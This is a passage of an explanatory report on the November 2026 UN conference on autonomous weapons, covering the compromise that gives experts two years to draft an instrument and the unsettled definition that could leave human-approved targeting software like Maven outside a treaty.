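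At the conference in November, the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to start negotiating a rule book, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The compromise of 21 November gives government experts two years to develop an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately, and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier.

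The decision therefore sets a timetable and leaves every condition open, including whether to ban attacks on people. The definition of an autonomous weapon is also unsettled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that nobody can agree on what the term means. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives the common description, which is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A treaty that used this description would not cover software like Maven, because a person approves each strike. An army could then obey the treaty in full while its officers click "accept" on targets that a vision model has found and that they have no time to check.
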